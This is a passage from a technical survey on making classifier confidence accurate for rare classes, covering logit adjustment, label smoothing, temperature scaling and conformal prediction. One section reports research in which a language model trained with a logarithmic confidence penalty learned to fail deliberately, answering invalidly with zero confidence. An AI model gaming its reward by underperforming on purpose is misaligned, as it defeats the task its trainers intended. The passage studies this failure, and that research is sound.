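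The failures on iWildCam may also reflect trouble with rare classes, since its species differ greatly in frequency. However, Jaeger and colleagues did not break down the scores by species, and the failures could also arise because the photographs are more varied than the CIFAR images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did not test class imbalance, but they expect it to harm scores based on logits first, because minority collapse makes the weights of rare classes merge. ConfidNet might escape some of this damage because it uses the features directly, but only if the features still distinguish the rare classes and training provides enough mistakes to learn from.

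### Rewarding language models for accurate stated confidence

A language model can state its confidence in words or numbers along with its answer. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, often rewards only correctness, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues add a penalty for inaccurate confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reward as

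reward = a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A right answer at confidence 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one earns −0.81.

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, where it is p². Since p² increases with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that answer's true probability.

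Not every penalty that favours honest confidence also favours good answers. With a logarithmic penalty, the expected reward at q = p is

p + p × ln p + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

Suppose a network receives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a logarithmic penalty based on its stated confidence. If an answer has a 34 percent chance of being right and the network reports that confidence honestly, its expected reward is about −0.30. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns more, because its reward is 0. Honest attempts beat deliberate failure only when the chance of being right exceeds about 65 percent. With a squared penalty, the same 34 percent attempt has an expected reward of about 0.12, and an honest attempt is better whenever it has any chance of being right.

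Damani and colleagues confirmed this on a small artificial task. With the logarithmic penalty, the model soon gave an invalid answer with zero confidence on nearly every question. Its accuracy and ECE were both 0.00. With the squared penalty, accuracy was 34.4 percent and ECE was 0.02.

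## Correcting confidence on rare classes

Developers can try to correct a network's confidence on rare classes by changing how it is trained, adjusting its outputs afterwards, or giving users a list of plausible classes instead of one answer. Most of these methods help the network recognise more rare cases. It is much less clear whether they make its confidence in those cases accurate, because researchers usually measure calibration over all classes together, on test sets with equal numbers of images per class.

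### Logit adjustment

Prior correction can also be part of training, as in the method of Xu, Chai and Yuan. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (2020) describes this version alongside correction after training. With an adjustable strength τ, the training loss is

loss = −ln softmax(logit + τ × ln prior)(correct class)

A τ of 1 matches Bayes' rule.

Suppose a network gives a photograph equal logits for cow and bobcat, and the priors are 0.98 for cow and 0.02 for bobcat. With τ = 1, the loss is −ln 0.02 = 3.91 if the animal is a bobcat and −ln 0.98 = 0.02 if it is a cow. Ordinary training would give a loss of 0.69 in both cases. To bring the bobcat loss down to 0.69, the network has to raise the bobcat logit 3.89 above the cow logit. With enough data, training with the adjusted loss minimises the balanced error, the error rate averaged over classes.

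The adjustment can be large. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) applies it to a dataset with 6,472 images of the most common species and 5 of the rarest, which makes a difference of 7.2 in the logits. A τ above 1 favours rare classes even more, but the outputs are then no longer correct probabilities. For the blurred wildlife photograph with evidence of 10 to 1 for bobcat, the correct probability on a balanced test is 0.91, but correcting the original network with τ = 1.5 would give 0.99.

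*How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) compares logit adjustment with resampling, which shows the network the same number of images from each class. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100.

| Correction | All classes | Common | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 45.8 | 64.3 | 49.7 | 18.2 |
| Logit adjustment | 47.2 | 62.4 | 48.8 | 26.1 |
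| Both | 45.0 | 48.7 | 51.0 | 31.4 |

Logit adjustment did much better on rare classes than resampling and lowered accuracy on common classes by only 1.9 points. Using both methods corrects for class imbalance twice. Combining them raised rare-class accuracy by another 5.3 points but lowered common-class accuracy by 13.7 points.

These gains are in accuracy, not calibration, and they may not hold when inputs are perturbed. When Wu and colleagues added the same correction to adversarial training, most of the improvement disappeared under adversarial attack.

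A trained network may also have learned a different prior from the one in its training data. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) therefore estimates the learned prior by averaging the network's output probabilities over images with the intended class mix. Suppose that mix is half bobcats and half cows, but the average probability for bobcat is 0.40. The method then multiplies every bobcat probability by 0.50/0.40 and every cow probability by 0.50/0.60. It raised the accuracy of twelve existing long-tailed models by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points.

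Correcting for class priors cannot teach a classifier what a rare class looks like. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that the assumption that training and test images match is doubtful for rare classes, because a few images represent such a class poorly.

### Label-aware smoothing

Zhong and colleagues soften the training labels most for the common classes, where they found the most overconfidence. They do this in a second stage of training, which retrains the last layer as Kang and colleagues did. An image's correct class y gets a target of 1 − ε(y), and the other K − 1 classes share the rest. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds the others by

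ln[(K − 1) × (1 − ε(y)) / ε(y)]

For CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, the label-smoothing factor ε is 0.4 for the class with 500 training images and 0.1 for the class with five. The target probabilities for the correct class are therefore 0.6 and 0.9, and the loss is lowest when the correct class's logit exceeds each of the others by 5.0 and 6.8, respectively.

On this dataset, label-aware smoothing had an accuracy of 47.0 percent and an ECE of 0.048, compared with 44.3 percent and 0.202 for giving rare classes more weight in the loss without smoothing. On ImageNet-LT, the full method raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 31.6 to 35.8 percent compared with a similar two-stage network without smoothing, but lowered accuracy on the most common classes from 62.9 to 61.7 percent.

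The method corrected confidence less well on iNaturalist 2018, a naturally imbalanced collection of 8,142 species. It left the network underconfident, with an ECE of 0.077. A simpler two-stage network had an ECE of 0.018, though it was 1.4 points less accurate. Smoothing can help only if the network would otherwise be overconfident.

Zhong and colleagues report accuracy by class group, but give ECE only for all classes combined. Their plots show that smoothing lowered the predicted probabilities for common and medium-sized classes and slightly raised them for rare ones. That rise improves calibration only if the network was underconfident on rare classes, which cannot be determined from the combined ECE. They used balanced test sets and did not test perturbed images.

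### Training on sets of images

Muttenthaler and colleagues train on small sets of images instead of single ones. In the simplest version, a set contains two images of one class and one image of another. The network computes logits for each image separately, adds them up, and has to identify the class that appears twice:

loss = −ln softmax(sum of the logits)(class of the pair)

Suppose a set contains two cows and a bobcat. The cows get cow logits of 2 and 1, the bobcat gets a bobcat logit of 3, and all other logits are 0. The logits for each class sum to 3, so the pair class, cow, gets a probability of 0.50 and the loss is 0.69. If the bobcat's logit were only 1, the probability would be 0.88 and the loss 0.13. A very large logit for a single image can therefore increase the loss even when it is for that image's correct class.

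The method also limits certainty about rare features. Suppose the images in two classes nearly all look the same, but a tiny share of class A images have a distinctive mark. Ordinary training would push the probability of A towards 1 whenever the mark appears. With this method, a set with two A images has twice as many chances to include a marked image as a set with one. Among sets with exactly one marked image, the pair class (the class with two images) is therefore A two thirds of the time. The other images give no information, so the best probability for a marked image is 2/3.

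This caution is useful when five training images agree by chance. However, it depends on the mark's share of the data, not on the number of marked images. In a large enough dataset, a mark that appeared on 10,000 images, all of class A, would still get a probability of about 2/3.

Muttenthaler and colleagues report better accuracy and calibration than with ordinary training, especially when training examples are few or very unevenly divided among classes. Their main calibration plots pool all classes. Because the method draws the pair class with equal probability, the network learns as if all classes were equally common. Its probabilities need another correction before use in a population where some classes are more common than others.

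### When rebalancing damages calibration

The simplest way to balance a dataset is to delete examples of the common classes. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite earlier findings that this biases a network's probabilities and that the usual remedies for imbalance do not improve calibration on rare classes.

Suppose a developer deletes 48 of every 49 cow photographs, so that cows and bobcats are equally common in training. An ideal network trained on the remaining photographs gives the same outputs as the earlier wildlife network after prior correction for a balanced test. Those outputs were badly overconfident about bobcats on the original mix. The table shows the full effect on that mix.

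| Result on the original mix | Trained on the original mix | Trained on a balanced mix |
|---|---|---|
| Bobcats recognised | 40% | 70% |
| Cows recognised | 99.8% | 96.8% |
| Confidence minus accuracy, bobcat predictions | 0 | +0.62 |
| Confidence minus accuracy, cow predictions | 0 | −0.23 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.25 |

Balancing helps the network find more bobcats, but it also makes the network overconfident about bobcats and underconfident about cows. The overconfidence is consistent with the overestimated risks in the earlier study of logistic regression.

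The developer can fix this by adjusting the outputs for how often each class really occurs, but that requires a good estimate of those frequencies, which was also the difficulty with the retinal scans.

Lowering the threshold for reporting a rare class finds more rare cases without distorting the probabilities. If missing a bobcat is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the rule that minimizes expected harm is to report a bobcat whenever its probability exceeds 1/11, or about 0.09. The blurred photograph is then reported as a possible bobcat, and the user still sees the correct probability of 0.17. Li and Zhang instead account for unequal harms during training, with an extra penalty for assigning rare-class images to common classes.

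### Moving the boundary according to sample size

In *Learning Confidence Bounds for Classification with Imbalanced Data*, Clifford, Erskine and colleagues (2024) adjust a trained two-class network according to how many examples each class has. "Confidence" in the title means statistical certainty that a bound holds, not the probability the network assigns to a prediction.

The network gives each example a score, and the method places the boundary somewhere between the two classes' average scores. Let R be the distance from a class's average to its farthest training example. The probability that a new example lies farther from the true average than all N training examples is 1/(N + 1), by the ranking argument behind Kalita and Singh's no-flip certificate.

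The true average is unknown, so the method extends R by a safety distance:

(R / √N) × [2 + √(2 × ln(1/δ))]

Here δ is the chance that the safety distance is too short. A small class needs a longer distance to reach the same certainty. The method chooses a δ for each class to minimise

loss = Σ over both classes [(1 − δ) / (N + 1) + δ]

The two extended distances must add up to the gap between the class averages, so making one class safer leaves less distance for the other.

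Suppose the common class has 1,000 examples and the rare class 10. Both have R = 1, and their averages are 4 apart.

| Boundary | Distance from common average | Distance from rare average | δ, common class | δ, rare class | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 2.0 | 2.0 | almost 0 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Best | 1.2 | 2.8 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.09 |

When the boundary is halfway between the class averages, the bound for the rare class is more likely to fail than to hold. Moving the boundary towards the common class fixes this and barely reduces certainty about the common class, because 1,000 examples are enough to locate that class precisely.

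Clifford and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 1,000 training examples in one class and 10 in the other. On a balanced test set, it raised accuracy from 66.7 to 91.1 percent, compared with 89 to 90 percent for four other ways of handling the imbalance. They also used skewed test sets, where any loss of accuracy on the common class is easier to see. For predicting bad outcomes in intensive care, accuracy fell from 84.1 to 80.2 percent, while the G-mean, the square root of the product of the two classes' accuracies, rose from 0.43 to 0.48.

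The method works only for two classes that the network already separates fairly well. Clifford and colleagues did not measure calibration error or test perturbed inputs. Moving the boundary has the same effect on predictions as adding a constant to one logit, so it can improve decisions about rare cases without making the probabilities accurate.

### Why one temperature may not be enough

Temperature scaling changes all confidences in the same direction, but common and rare classes may need opposite corrections. On the balanced wildlife test, the original network's cow predictions were overconfident by 0.34 and its bobcat predictions were underconfident by 0.20. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence in both, which reduces the error for cows but increases it for bobcats.

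Temperature scaling cannot fully correct some confidence errors. In the balanced test, one group of "cow" predictions was right only 9 percent of the time. With two classes, the confidence of the predicted class cannot fall below 0.50, so scaling leaves a gap of at least 0.41 between confidence and accuracy. Prior correction can remove this gap by changing the prediction to "bobcat".

Chen and Su (2023), in *Transfer Knowledge from Head to Tail*, argue that a temperature fitted on long-tailed held-out data does not carry over to a balanced test. Their method describes each class by a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with an average and a spread. A rare class has too few examples to estimate this curve well, so the method borrows statistics from common classes. It then weights each rare-class example based on how likely the example is under the improved estimate. An example three times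 as likely as the original data suggested should count three times as much in the calibration. This can help only if rare classes vary in similar ways to the common classes the method borrows from.

*Class-Distribution-Aware Calibration for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2021) sets a temperature for each class based on its frequency. Unlike a single temperature, separate temperatures can change the prediction. For example, dividing logits of 4.0 and 3.6 by temperatures of 2.0 and 1.5 gives 2.0 and 2.4, so the prediction switches to the second class.

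### Temperatures that depend on the input

Chakraborty and colleagues choose a temperature for each image from the rank of its confidence. Let q be the share of held-out predictions whose confidence is no higher than this one. The temperature is

T = a × (1 − q) + b

The positive constants a and b are chosen to minimise the average loss on held-out images. With a = 2 and b = 1, the most confident prediction has a temperature of 1, and one in the middle of the ranking has a temperature of 2. As with ordinary temperature scaling, the predicted class stays the same, so the method does not reduce accuracy on common classes or recover missed rare cases.

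The table shows ECE on CIFAR-100-LT.

| Network | Imbalance factor | No correction | One temperature | Rank-based temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 0.191 | 0.182 | 0.035 |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 0.195 | 0.192 | 0.038 |
| ViT-B/16 | 10 | 0.241 | 0.242 | 0.035 |
| ResNet-18 | 100 | 0.458 | 0.405 | 0.023 |
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 0.486 | 0.443 | 0.051 |
| ViT-B/16 | 100 | 0.525 | 0.492 | 0.084 |

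The improvement is large, but a single temperature does not always perform poorly. In the 2021 study, a single temperature of 1.55 lowered a ResNet-18's ECE from 0.180 to 0.043 on the same dataset at an imbalance factor of 10. The difference may come from the held-out images used to fit the temperature. Chakraborty and colleagues describe theirs as highly skewed, and a temperature fitted on balanced images would suit a balanced test much better.

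Given that explanation, it is not obvious why the new method's one extra constant should remove almost all of the error. The method's formula is nearly the same as a single temperature when *a* is close to zero, and both methods are fitted on skewed held-out images, which give no indication that the test will be balanced.

The paper's ImageNet-LT results are harder to trust because four of the five pre-correction ECE values are identical to those for balanced ImageNet, which suggests a copying error.

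Chakraborty and colleagues also tested corrupted images. At the strongest level of corruption, a vision transformer's average ECE was 0.330 without correction, 0.293 with a single temperature and 0.099 with the rank-based temperature. That network was trained on balanced data, so the test does not combine rare classes with corruption. On the naturally imbalanced HAM10000 skin images, the rank-based method lowered a ResNet-50's ECE from 0.078 to 0.018. All these scores were calculated over all classes together, not for each class separately.

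### Prediction sets with a guarantee for each class

Conformal prediction produces a set of classes instead of correcting a single probability. The set contains the true class with a chosen probability, called the coverage. Each class's score is 1 minus its predicted probability, and the set includes every class whose score is at or below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.80, and the network gives cow a probability of 0.60, deer 0.25 and bobcat 0.15. The scores are 0.40, 0.75 and 0.85, so the set contains cow and deer.

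The threshold comes from n labelled images that the network did not train on. For 95 percent coverage, sort the scores of their true classes from lowest to highest and take the one at position

(n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up

The guarantee follows from the same ranking argument as the no-flip certificate, and it holds on average over all classes. If 98 percent of animals are cows, the sets could reach 95 percent coverage by including the true class for 97 percent of cows and for no bobcats.

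Class-wise conformal prediction avoids this by setting a separate threshold for each class from that class's images. If the bobcat threshold in the example were 0.90, the set would include bobcat too. But the method fails when a class has only ten labelled images, because the threshold would be the score at position 11 × 0.95 = 10.45, rounded up to 11, and there are only ten scores.

Setting the threshold at the highest of the ten scores guarantees only 90.9 percent coverage because, by the ranking argument, a new bobcat photograph scores above all ten with probability 1/11, or 9.1 percent. To guarantee 95 percent, the method has to make the threshold infinite, which puts "bobcat" in every set whatever the photograph shows. If 300 of 1,000 classes need an infinite threshold, every set contains at least 300 classes.

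A finite threshold for 95 percent coverage requires at least 19 images, because 20 × 0.95 = 19. With 19 images, the threshold is the highest of their scores, so one unusual image can determine it. The coverage guarantee is also an average over possible samples of 19 images. The chance that a sample gives true coverage below 90 percent is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14 percent.

### Training for smaller sets

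A network can learn to produce smaller prediction sets. Earlier methods add one penalty for large sets, which the common classes dominate. Marani, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Class Adaptive Conformal Training*, use a separate penalty weight for each class. After each pass through the training data, they measure the average set size for every class on validation images and update its weight:

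new weight = max(0, old weight + ρ × (average set size − target size))

If the weight is 0.5, ρ is 1, and a class has an average set size of 3 and a target of 1, the new weight is 2.5. The factor ρ also grows if a class stays above its target without improving.

The table shows results for long-tailed data at 90 percent coverage. The coverage gap is how far the coverage of individual classes is from 90 percent, in percentage points. DPSM is a 2025 method with a single penalty.

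| Training | Set size, CIFAR-100-LT | Coverage gap | Set size, ImageNet-LT | Coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.30 | 6.90 | 9.25 | 5.32 |
| DPSM | 4.21 | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.71 |
| One penalty per class | 3.03 | 4.53 | 4.99 | 4.40 |

The sets became much smaller without loss of overall coverage. Coverage was only slightly more even than with DPSM, and the guarantee still applies only on average over all classes. In Marani and colleagues' per-class results on CIFAR-10-LT, set size and coverage worsened less on rare classes than with earlier methods.

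The experiments used long-tailed training data but balanced calibration and test sets. In practice, a class with few training images would seldom have plenty of calibration images. The main experiments also did not include perturbed images.

### Classes without calibration data

Some rare classes have no labelled images left after training. *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) estimates a threshold for such a class from the network's last layer. A class whose weight vector lies close to those of many other classes is easy to confuse with them and probably needs a looser threshold.

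The method first measures how much each well-sampled class's own threshold differs from the shared one. A simple regression then predicts this difference from the length of the class's weight vector, its distance to other vectors and a few similar quantities. The method applies only about a tenth of the predicted difference, because one very bad prediction can ruin a class's coverage. Finally, it shifts all thresholds together to restore overall coverage.

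For one ImageNet class without calibration images, the threshold rose from 0.966 to 0.981. The prediction set then included the class when its predicted probability was at least 1.9 percent, instead of 3.4 percent, and coverage for the class rose from 66 to 75 percent.

In the main experiment, Octadion and colleagues deleted all calibration images for 300 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, aimed for 90 percent coverage, and compared methods at the same average set size. Their method raised the coverage of the worst of these classes by 5.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of 0.6 to 11.0. The best of eight existing methods raised it by 1.6 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. In one run, 11 percent of classes gained coverage and 43 percent lost coverage, by 0.4 points on average.

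The network was trained on many images of each of these classes, so they were not truly rare. When the researchers distorted the weight vectors by about as much as those of real rare classes differ, the gain became a loss of 1.4 points. On Pl@ntNet-300K, a long-tailed set of plant photographs, the gain was 1.9 points among classes with at least 75 test images. On iNaturalist, the gain was zero. The coverage guarantee does not apply to classes without calibration data.

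Perturbations can reduce coverage far more than the method improves it. The researchers set thresholds on clean ImageNet images and then applied 15 kinds of corruption. Under the strongest contrast change, overall coverage fell to 5.3 percent and about three quarters of images got an empty prediction set. Across all the corruption tests, the method improved worst-class coverage by only 0.3 percentage points.

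Octadion and colleagues found that with fewer than about 35 test images per class, even thresholds chosen using the test labels showed no improvement in worst-class coverage. The median class has three held-out images in Pl@ntNet-300K and two in iNaturalist. If a method seems not to help rare classes on these datasets, the test set may be too small to detect a benefit.
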